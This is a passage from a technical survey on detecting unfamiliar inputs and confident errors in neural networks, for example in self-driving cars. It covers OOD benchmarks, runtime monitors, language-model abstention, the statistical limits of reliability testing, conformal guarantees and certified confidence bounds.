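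ACET didn't have this effect on familiar test images, perhaps because the noise it trains on looks so unlike any cat or truck. An outlier photograph may look like a cat in bad light, so a network that learns to be unsure about outliers may also become unsure about badly lit cats. For a German car in Austria, this would mean more warnings about unfamiliar signs, but also more mistakes on redrawn versions of familiar ones.

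Adding an "unknown" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network correctly treated bottles and cans as unknown, since they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Outliers work best when they resemble the inputs the system will receive, and a designer who could predict those inputs could collect photographs of them.

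### Near and far images on current benchmarks

Early papers each used their own unfamiliar images, which made their results hard to compare. *OpenOOD* (2022) provided a common set of tests, with AUROC as the main measure, and noted that research was moving towards near OOD images. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) extended the comparison to nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

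Detectors often do well on images far from the training data and much worse on near ones. With ordinary training, the digit network of Hein and colleagues had an AUROC of 99.6% on grey photographs but 88.3% on handwritten letters. The gap remains with larger datasets and newer networks. Li and colleagues tested logit-based scores on 14 networks trained to recognise the ImageNet-1K classes. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. On photographs of striped textures, the scores did no better than chance.

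A car that relied on such a score would accept most unfamiliar objects if the ones on its roads were as hard to distinguish from familiar objects as those in the test. They may be easier to distinguish, since road scenes vary less than ImageNet, or harder, since designers make new road signs look like existing ones.

*OpenOOD v1.5* also includes full-spectrum detection, which tests whether a system accepts familiar objects under new conditions while detecting new classes. The standard test has little fog in its familiar images, so a detector can reject every foggy photograph without penalty, whereas the full-spectrum test penalizes it for rejecting a known object in fog. This is closer to what a car needs, though it still doesn't measure whether the network's answer was right.

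### Errors or unfamiliar inputs

Guérin and colleagues tested how much safety even a perfect OOD detector would provide. They simulated one by using their knowledge of which dataset each image came from. They tested two networks on 27 unfamiliar datasets, which included new classes, changed conditions and deliberate attacks, and counted how many of each network's errors the detector caught.

On datasets with new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the errors, and it did worse on the other two kinds of dataset. It rejected every unfamiliar image, so all the errors it missed were on familiar ones.

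The share of errors that a perfect detector of unfamiliar images misses depends on how common those images are. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new class. In a test with 10,000 of each, the detector catches 10,000 of 10,600 errors, or 94%. On a road where 1 image in 100 is unfamiliar, the network makes 694 errors in 10,000 images, 100 on unfamiliar images and 594 on familiar ones. The detector then catches 100 of the 694, or 14%.

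Ranking monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar images can also lead an engineer to choose the wrong one. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including Outside-the-Box, which records the range of a network's internal values on training images and rejects any image whose values fall outside it. Outside-the-Box caught the largest share of the network's errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar images. When they left out the training images that the network got wrong, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were errors stayed at 68%.

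For most of the monitors, Guérin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best balance on each test. An engineer has to choose a threshold before seeing the unfamiliar images, so these monitors would probably perform worse in real use. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* studies how to make that choice.

Unfamiliar inputs still deserve separate attention. Engineers can measure the error rate on familiar images and design the rest of the car around it, for instance by combining several images of the same sign, but they can't do this for objects that nobody has photographed. A monitor that catches only 14% of all errors could still be valuable if the designers had no other way to plan for those errors.

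### Whether classifiers can detect unfamiliar inputs at all

Li and colleagues accept that OOD detectors should look for unfamiliar inputs, but argue that a network trained only to tell familiar classes apart can't be expected to detect them. Detectors built on such a network measure whether it is unsure about the label or whether its internal values are unusual, and neither is the same as whether the input came from another distribution.

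In one experiment, researchers trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. They scored each image by how far the network's internal values lay from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how much the values vary in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). The score distinguished dogs from the trained classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the internal values for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats.

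To measure how much such overlap matters in larger networks, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal values for familiar and unfamiliar images, using labels that no real detector would have. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC stayed below 95% for difficult near OOD images. They call the shortfall from 100% irreducible, which is slightly too strong because their classifier could only draw a flat boundary and a more flexible one might have done better.

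Real detectors did even worse, mainly because many internal values don't help distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But Li and colleagues needed the unfamiliar images to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

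Training on more familiar data can make some methods worse at recognizing unfamiliar inputs. In the Bayesian two-class example, uncertainty about the weight limited confidence far from the data to about 0.96. If more training examples reduced the weight's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1, the limit would rise to within a trillionth of 1. Li and colleagues similarly found that a last-layer Bayesian network detected unfamiliar images less well as they added familiar ones to its training data.

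A better model of the familiar data can be worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two Gaussian distributions of standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for familiar inputs and mean 2 for unfamiliar ones. The exact density of the familiar inputs is symmetric around 0, so a detector based on it ranks inputs by their distance from 0. Its AUROC is about 0.86. Treating larger values as more suspicious gives 0.92, even though this corresponds to a very poor model of the familiar data. If the unfamiliar inputs had mean −2 instead, this second rule would score 0.08. A designer can do better than the exact density only by knowing on which side of 0 the unfamiliar inputs will appear.

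Some of these failures matter less for safety than they seem to. Networks are often unsure about familiar photographs that show several objects, which makes these photographs hard to separate from unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues count this as a failure, but a safety engineer may be happy to reject an ambiguous photograph, since the network's answer may well be wrong. Both would count it as a failure when a network confidently labels a dog "cat".

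*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to the critique and largely supports it. It finds a similar gap between detectors and classifiers trained on the unfamiliar images. But it shows that a flawed test can make detection look much worse than it is. One near-OOD benchmark included a class from the training data among its unfamiliar images. Correcting this mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

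Li and colleagues suggest developing methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Such methods need some assumption about the other distributions, for the same reason that Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results needed one.

### A monitor trained on missed pedestrians

An engineer can train a monitor to catch errors by using examples of them. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) did this for pedestrian detection in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*. They ran a detector on about 64,000 photographs containing people and marked a photograph as unsafe if the detector missed anyone. Such a monitor can catch missed pedestrians, which a confidence threshold can't.

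The monitor compares two descriptions of each photograph, one from the detector's internal values and the other from DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without labels. It turns each description into a list of 64 numbers, which gives a direction in a 64-dimensional space. Training makes the two directions similar for safe photographs and different for unsafe ones. The cosine of the angle between them measures how similar they are, and the monitor accepts a photograph only if this cosine is above 0.843.

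The cosine between two random directions in 64 dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√64, or 0.125. A value of 0.843 is almost seven standard deviations above that average. If an input produced two descriptions pointing in random directions, it would therefore almost certainly trigger a warning.

The monitor worked well on familiar kinds of photograph. The detector alone found 64.3% of the people. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, the detector found 84.5% of them, with the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate. Three standard OOD detectors raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. This strongly supports Guérin and colleagues' position, since looking for unfamiliar inputs hardly helped with errors on familiar ones.

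The new monitor's advantage almost disappeared on unfamiliar kinds of image. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold and tested cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and photographs in bad weather. In the images the new monitor accepted, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people, compared with 32.8% in those accepted by the best of the three OOD detectors. The new monitor did worse than two of the OOD detectors on sketches but did best in bad weather, which matters most for a car, with 71.4%.

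A drawing of a person evidently doesn't change the two descriptions in random directions. The monitor learned to recognize errors from familiar photographs, but it is also a neural network and can receive unfamiliar inputs. If it accepts the detector's output on a cartoon where the detector found only one in five people, the monitor has also made a confident error.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

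Dario and colleagues combined several kinds of monitor in their study of runway detection. They trained a small detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. Testing on the same runways would have made the detector look better than it is, because images of the same runway are so similar.

The three monitors work in sequence:

- The position monitor runs before the detector. It accepts distances between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles, for example, and roll angles of up to 10 degrees.
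- The image monitor measures brightness, saturation, the amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are). It rejects an image if any of these is extreme compared with the training images.
- The internal monitor runs after the detector. It groups the last-layer values from correct training detections and records the range of each group, much as Outside-the-Box does. It rejects values outside these ranges.

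Dario and colleagues count the detector as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or draws a false box. A box is correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the total area the two cover. By this strict standard, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images.

They then measured two shares of all the images. The residual hazard is the share on which the detector is wrong but the monitors accept the result. The availability cost is the share on which the detector is right but the monitors reject the result. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

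| Monitors | Wrong and rejected | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of rejected images that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| Position and internal | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 27% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard by almost half, from 20.2% to 10.5%. Each caught mostly different errors, which Dario and colleagues take as evidence that the three types complement one another. But the monitors also rejected a correct result on 31.1% of all images, or about 39% of the images the detector got right. Dario and colleagues judge this availability insufficient for safety-critical use.

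The last column makes the result look even weaker. The detector is wrong on about 20% of all images, so it would also be wrong on about 20% of the images that a monitor rejected at random. The position and image monitors do only slightly better. Together, the three monitors reject 40.8% of images and reduce the residual hazard to 10.5%. Rejecting that many at random would have reduced it to about 12.0%. Among the images that all three accept, the detector is still wrong on 17.7%.

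This comparison is a little unfair as a test of the position monitor, which is designed to enforce the operational design domain (ODD) rather than to find errors. If the aircraft is outside the permitted approach, designers want a rejection even when the detector is right. The image monitor's results on ordinary images can't be explained this way, but it was built as a simple illustration, and a more advanced one might do better.

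In a further test, Dario and colleagues degraded the images with brightness changes, two kinds of blur, fog and noise, at three levels each. The position monitor can't detect any of these, so they tested only the other two. Some of the results were:

| Degradation | Detector wrong | Image monitor: residual hazard | Image monitor: availability cost | Internal monitor: residual hazard | Internal monitor: availability cost |
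| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light fog | 24.2% | 15.3% | 31.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 21.3% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 0.0% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 8.5% |

The internal monitor was the most selective on ordinary images, but under heavy noise it missed almost all the errors. It relies on the detector's internal values, which the noise also disturbs. The image monitor left no residual hazard under heavy noise because it rejected every image. This is sensible when the camera is failing and the detector is wrong four times in five. But in heavy fog it rejected about 95% of images, although the detector was right on more than 70% of them.

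Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable here because such conditions are rare. They may be rare over a year of flights, but an aircraft that encounters fog will capture many foggy images in a row. If most of these are rejected, the aircraft needs another way to find the runway or has to go around.

The image monitor also performed poorly on medium frosted blur, catching fewer than one error in six. The blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate without changing the four image properties much. An engineer who tested only noise and strong brightness changes would have found no residual hazard.

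### When language models should decline to answer

For a language model, the equivalent of a low-confidence output is often a statement that it doesn't know. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether 20 models would respond this way on 20 datasets, which include questions with unknown answers, false premises or missing information. For example, a medical question might leave out the patient's age when the right dose depends on it.

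Larger models were little better at declining such questions. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even on the mathematics and science questions this training is meant to help with. A carefully written instruction to abstain helped but didn't solve the problem. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

One explanation is that common tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that if a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model scores best by always guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average,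 so abstaining, which earns nothing, is better when p is below 0.9. But a model can follow this rule only if it can estimate p well, which is the original problem on unfamiliar questions.

Models that also accept images have similar difficulties. In *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (2025), Miyai and colleagues tested such models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, either removing the right answer from the options or pairing the question with an unrelated picture. Many models that did well on the original questions still picked one of the options. A traffic-sign classifier is in the same position when it sees a sign that isn't on its list, but unlike these models, it can't write that none of the options fit.

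Thresholds on a language model's scores can also fail to separate unfamiliar text from familiar text. Li and colleagues took a model trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another and gave it sentence pairs from two other collections. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, more than 92% of the pairs from each new collection also passed. This isn't necessarily dangerous, because one of the collections poses the same task with the same three labels, and the model may have been right on many of those pairs. A monitor that rejected them all would have greatly reduced the system's availability.

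Testers can't easily tell what is unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the public web. Its training data probably include Austrian traffic signs, Indian direction boards and photographs of people pushing bicycles at night. Developers rarely publish the data in full, so outside testers usually can't check whether the model was trained on a supposedly new image. *AbstentionBench* avoids this problem by classifying questions by whether they have a good answer, which doesn't depend on the training data.

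Having an image in the training data doesn't guarantee a right answer. A rare sign might appear only twice among billions of training images, and the model may learn nothing useful about it. To get images that weren't in the training data, a tester can photograph signs put up after the data were collected, though the data may still include thousands of signs that look much the same.

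## How much testing on samples can show

Suppose engineers test a network on 1,000 unfamiliar signs and its confidence is low on every one. Its true rate of confident errors could still be 1 in 1,000, because a network with that rate would have a 37% chance of passing the same test.

### The rule of three

If a network makes a confident error on a share p of unfamiliar inputs, and the test inputs are independent draws from the same source, its chance of getting through n tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

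(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a confident error, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3 in 1,000. The 95% confidence describes the test, not the network. A network with a higher error rate would make at least one confident error in 1,000 such tests at least 95% of the time.

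The 30,000 failure-free tests in the earlier hypothetical example come from this rule, applied to a target of at most 1 confident error in 10,000 unfamiliar inputs. If a vehicle encounters one unfamiliar input every 1,000 hours, collecting 30,000 of them takes 30 million hours. That is about 3,400 years for one vehicle running day and night, or 3.4 years for a fleet of 1,000.

One confident error during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n, so the engineers would need 47,000 or 63,000 tests. A network that only just meets the target will nearly always fail the original test, since it makes three confident errors in 30,000 inputs on average. Even a network with a tenth of that error rate has a 26% chance of failing.

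The tests also have to be independent. If 30,000 video images show only 300 different objects, they are worth much closer to 300 tests.

### What earlier work on software found

Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks were common. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies tested together would take an average of 114 years to produce one. Using the rule of three to show that the system meets the requirement would take three times as long.

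Such requirements are less extreme than they sound. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has a probability of about 0.1 of at least one failure in 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

Testing can still take too long even if engineers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

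Retraining a network makes it harder to show by testing that the network is reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that an attempted fix can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is to run the software for a long time afterwards. Retraining can change every weight, whereas a conventional fix often changes only a few lines of code. Strictly, the count of failure-free tests should restart with each new version.

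Butler and Finelli find an exception for systems that receive few inputs in service and that engineers can test quickly. For a system that receives one input a month and takes 0.1 seconds per test, they calculate an expected test time of only 16 days. Unfamiliar inputs are similarly rare on the road, and a computer can run a network on 30,000 stored images in 50 minutes at 0.1 seconds each. The hard part is obtaining 30,000 independent images that represent the unfamiliar inputs a vehicle will meet.

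### How far a car would have to drive

Cars tested in traffic encounter unfamiliar inputs as often as they naturally occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive to demonstrate their safety this way. They used American rates for human drivers of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

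| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

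The first row applies the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 failures per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. The second row requires enough miles to observe about 96 failures. The third allows a 20% chance that the test misses a real improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

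Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles by September 2026, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This is almost exactly the distance in the first row, but the cars didn't cover it without a death. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, was hit by another car and died. The Waymo car may well have done nothing wrong, but the death still counts here because the human rate also includes deaths that the driver didn't cause. Counting that death alone, the upper bound is about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate.

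The evidence on less serious crashes is much stronger, as expected from the table. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with human driving in the same four areas. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives an overall crash rate 68% lower than for human drivers, with results ranging from 76% lower in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In San Francisco, the rate was 35% lower. The crashes also happened on different types of road. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, reports that half of Waymo's crashes were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% for human drivers.

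Engineers also can't infer from a low crash rate how a network treats unfamiliar inputs. Driving 271 million miles at 25 miles per hour takes 10.8 million hours. If Waymo's cars met an unfamiliar input every 1,000 hours, as in the invented example, they would have met about 10,800, roughly a third of the number needed. Waymo would also have to identify those inputs in its recordings and check the network's confidence on each. Its software has also changed many times over those miles.

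### Ways to manage with fewer tests

Kalra and Paddock suggest simulation as one supplement to driving, though they expect some uncertainty to remain. A simulator can produce 30,000 encounters overnight, but its images differ from real ones and contain only objects that somebody thought to include. Let δ be the share of encounters in which the network makes a confident error on the real image but not on the simulated one. The real error rate can then be as high as the simulated rate plus δ. To support a target of 1 in 10,000, δ has to be below 1 in 10,000, and showing this directly would take about 30,000 real images with matching simulations. Simulation is more useful when the change is easy to model, such as a new camera angle, or when engineers want to find failures rather than estimate their rate.

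Testing rare cases deliberately can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose engineers know that confident errors happen only at night in heavy rain, and that 1% of unfamiliar inputs arrive in those conditions. The overall target of 1 in 10,000 then allows an error rate of 1 in 100 in those conditions, and 300 tests are enough to show that. But if 5% of unfamiliar inputs actually arrive in those conditions, the overall rate could be five times the target. If errors also happen in daylight, the 300 tests will miss them. This method is much safer for weather, where records give the frequencies, than for objects that nobody has listed.

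Splitting the requirement between two networks would take even less testing if their errors were independent. Each network might then need an error rate of only 1 in 100, which 300 tests of each could show. But Butler and Finelli show why testing can't easily confirm independence. Suppose each of two versions of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, 100 years of testing will most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

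Evidence from before the test can also count. In Littlewood and Strigini's model, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without a failure should give another t hours without one a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000. In a simple version of the model, prior evidence has the same effect as b extra hours of successful testing, which changes the probability to

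(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t).

After a 1,000-hour test, the chance of a million failure-free hours is 50% only if b is 999,000, so almost all the confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test.

A developer's record rarely justifies such a strong belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, again with no prior opinion, a method that has succeeded on all n earlier products has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding on the next. After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a sign reader deployed in a new country. Prior evidence helps most with small changes to a system that has run for a very long time.

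Testing is still useful. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while warning that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Where the unfamiliar inputs come from

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs from the same source as the test inputs. Engineers can sample road images from Vienna in June, but they can't sample "everything unlike the training data" because it includes Austrian signs, static, decorative boards and objects that don't exist yet, and none of these has a defined probability. Engineers have to choose how much of each to include in the test, and the bound depends on their choice.

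Suppose 30,000 unfamiliar test images include 30 decorative boards, and the network gives low confidence to all 30,000. For the whole mixture, the bound is 1 in 10,000. For the boards alone, it is 3/30, or 1 in 10. If the car then moves to a city where half of all unfamiliar inputs are decorative boards, the overall error rate could be about 5%, which is 500 times the target. (Random tests can also miss confident errors that a deliberate search finds easily, as happened with images close to noise.)

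The narrower set of unfamiliar inputs that a given fleet will meet in a given city this year does have a distribution. Engineers can sample from it by recording images from the cars' cameras, but they must then find the unfamiliar inputs among them. Keeping only the images that get low-confidence outputs would discard the confident errors they are looking for. Checking randomly chosen images avoids this bias, but unfamiliar objects can be rare. If a car records 10 images a second and meets one unfamiliar object every 1,000 hours, it records 36 million images between one such object and the next.

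### Conformal tests and their one-sided guarantee

Conformal testing lets engineers set a monitor's false-alarm rate in advance, whatever the network. Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the theory in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005).

1. Set aside 999 familiar images that the network didn't see in training.
2. Give each one a strangeness score, such as 1 minus the network's confidence.
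3. Score the new image in the same way, and calculate p = (1 + the number of set-aside images at least as strange) / 1,000.
4. Reject the new image if p is 0.01 or less, which means that it is among the ten strangest of the 1,000.

The guarantee requires the new image to be exchangeable with the other 999, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The new image is then equally likely to take any rank from first to thousandth, so its chance of being among the ten strangest is 1%, or less if there are ties. The 1% is an average over possible choices of the 999 images. For one particular choice, the false-alarm rate typically differs from 1% by about 0.3 percentage points.

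An unfamiliar image isn't exchangeable with familiar ones, so the argument doesn't limit how often the monitor misses unfamiliar images. For example, a monitor that used a random number as its strangeness score would still have the guaranteed 1% false-alarm rate, but it would accept 99% of unfamiliar images.

A real confidence score can do even worse. In the earlier two-class ReLU example, the network was more confident at x = 10 than at any familiar input. The strangeness score at x = 10 is lower than all 999 others, so p = 1 and the monitor accepts the input without violating its false-alarm guarantee.

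Exchangeability is a slightly weaker assumption than what Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that training, test and run-time data are independent draws from one distribution. They say developers commonly assume this, but it fails whenever an unfamiliar input arrives.

Engineers can reverse the test by setting aside 999 Austrian signs instead and choosing a threshold that accepts at most 1% of new ones. This guarantees a miss rate only for signs exchangeable with the Austrian ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover an Indian direction board. The threshold may also reject many familiar German signs.

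### Guarantees when the data change

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends conformal methods to some kinds of shift. It weights each set-aside example by its probability in the new conditions divided by its probability in the old ones. If night images make up 20% of the set-aside data but 50% of the car's current images, each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each day image 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. This works when familiar objects become more or less common. A sign that could never have appeared in the old data has an old probability of zero, so no weight can represent it.

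*WATCH* (2025), by Prinster, Han and colleagues, applies weighted conformal scores to a continuous stream of data. It tests whether the data are exchangeable by imagining a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that the p-values will be unusually distributed. As long as the data are exchangeable, the bets are fair, so an alarm set to go off when the gambler reaches 100 dollars has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the system runs. The weights let the monitor adapt to mild covariate shifts without raising an alarm. But the delay before a real alarm depends on the new data, and an alarm that needs evidence from many images can come too late for a single strange object in the road.

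Aolaritei, Wang and colleagues (2025) allow for shifts of limited size but unknown form in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy–Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*. Applied to strangeness scores, their method lets a share ρ of the inputs change arbitrarily and the scores of the rest move by up to ε. To keep false alarms below 5% with ρ = 2%, an engineer finds the score that only 3% of familiar images exceed and adds ε to it. The higher rejection threshold also makes the monitor accept more unfamiliar inputs.

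The same calculation can give an upper limit on the miss rate if engineers start from a collection of unfamiliar signs and assume that future ones differ from it by no more than ρ and ε. For a target of 1 miss in 10,000, ρ has to be below 1 in 10,000. Checking from samples that ρ is this small would again take at least 30,000 of the future signs.

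## Proving low confidence for a whole region of inputs

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has photographed or simulated. For a region R of the input space and a limit τ, the property to prove is

p_k(x) ≤ τ for every input x in R and every class k.

A certificate is a proof that a given network's confidence does not exceed τ for any input in R. If τ is below the monitor's threshold, every input in R produces a low-confidence output, so the network can't make a confident error there. The proof doesn't depend on how often such inputs occur.

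Searching for counterexamples cannot replace a proof, because a weak search can miss them. In its original tests, ATOM, a training method related to ACET, detected unfamiliar images almost perfectly, even after a search had altered each image to raise the network's confidence. *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, 2021) repeated the test with stronger searches but allowed only a third as much change per pixel. The AUROC of the ATOM network trained on CIFAR-10 fell to 14.4% on altered CIFAR-100 images.

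### How bounds on logits limit confidence

Since confidence depends only on the differences between logits, a proof can work with those. In terms of the differences, the probability of class k is

p_k = 1 / (1 + the sum of exp(z_l − z_k) over the other classes l).

Suppose that nowhere in the region does any logit exceed another by more than δ. Every term in the sum is then at least exp(−δ), so with K classes

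confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−δ)).

With ten classes and δ = 0.5, the limit is 1/(1 + 9 × 0.607), or about 0.155, close to the minimum of 0.1. It rises to 0.45 for δ = 2 and 0.94 for δ = 5. Proving that no difference exceeds 3.9 is enough to guarantee confidence below a threshold of 0.85.

### Interval bounds on a small network

In most of this work, the region is the set of all images that differ from a chosen image by at most ε in each pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Researchers call this region a ball of radius ε, although for an image with only two pixels it is a square.

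Interval bound propagation starts with the range of each pixel and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain each unit's output. To find a unit's largest possible value, it takes the upper end of each input with a positive weight and the lower end of each input with a negative weight. For the smallest value, it does the opposite.

Take a network with two inputs and a ball of radius 0.1 around the point (0.5, 0.3), so that x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4. The network has two hidden units and two logits:

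h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)

z₁ = 2h₁ + h₂ and z₂ = h₁ + 2h₂

1. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 and the largest is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.4.
2. In the same way, h₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
3. The difference z₂ − z₁ equals h₂ − h₁, which is at most 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The opposite difference is at most 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.
4. With two classes and δ = 0.5, confidence is at most 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or 0.62.

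Step 3 subtracts the logits before bounding them because bounding each logit separately would allow z₂ to be 1.4 while z₁ is 0.1, which would give a limit of 0.79.

The true maximum confidence in this ball is 0.57. Interval bounds overestimate it because they treat h₁ and h₂ as independent, even though h₁ is 0 only when x₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.6. Each layer can add more of these impossible combinations, so for deep networks the bounds are often too loose to be useful. But they take little more computation than running the network twice. They are also easy to differentiate, so engineers can train a network to make them tight.

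### Low confidence far from the training data

Interval bounds can't help with inputs infinitely far away, where the confidence of a standard ReLU network tends to 1. To prevent this, Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, changed how the network computes its final probabilities. Their method, certified certain uncertainty (CCU), combines the classifier with two density models, one for familiar images (i) and one for a large collection of outlier images (o):

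p(k|x) = [p(k|x, i) p(x|i) + (λ/K) p(x|o)] / [p(x|i) + λ p(x|o)]

Here p(k|x, i) is the usual softmax probability, p(x|i) and p(x|o) are the densities of familiar images and outliers, and λ is the assumed ratio of outliers to familiar images, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. The formula gives nearly the usual softmax probabilities where p(x|i) is much higher than p(x|o), and nearly 1/K for every class where it is much lower. The most probable class stays the same in either case.

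Each density model is a sum of 100 Gaussians, whose densities are easy to control far from the data. Deep generative models describe images far better, but nobody can control their densities there. Training keeps every Gaussian in the outlier model at least twice as wide as the widest one in the model of familiar data. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so the outlier density eventually becomes much larger than the familiar one in every direction.

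For example, take ten classes and one input x, with a familiar bump of standard deviation 1 and an outlier bump of standard deviation 2, both centred on 0. The ratio of the familiar density to the outlier density is r = 2 exp(−3x²/8). Even if the classifier itself is certain, the combined confidence can't exceed (r + 0.1)/(r + 1). This is 0.38 at x = 2 and 0.104 at x = 4. (At x = 0 it is only 0.70, which would be a poor result for a familiar input. With thousands of pixels, a narrow bump has a far higher peak than a wide one, so the limit there can be very close to 1.)

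Confidence tends to 1/K as the distance from the nearest training example grows without limit, whatever the classifier outputs. For any chosen margin above 1/K, Meinke and Hein's theorem gives an explicit distance, calculated from the positions and widths of the bumps, beyond which confidence stays within that margin.

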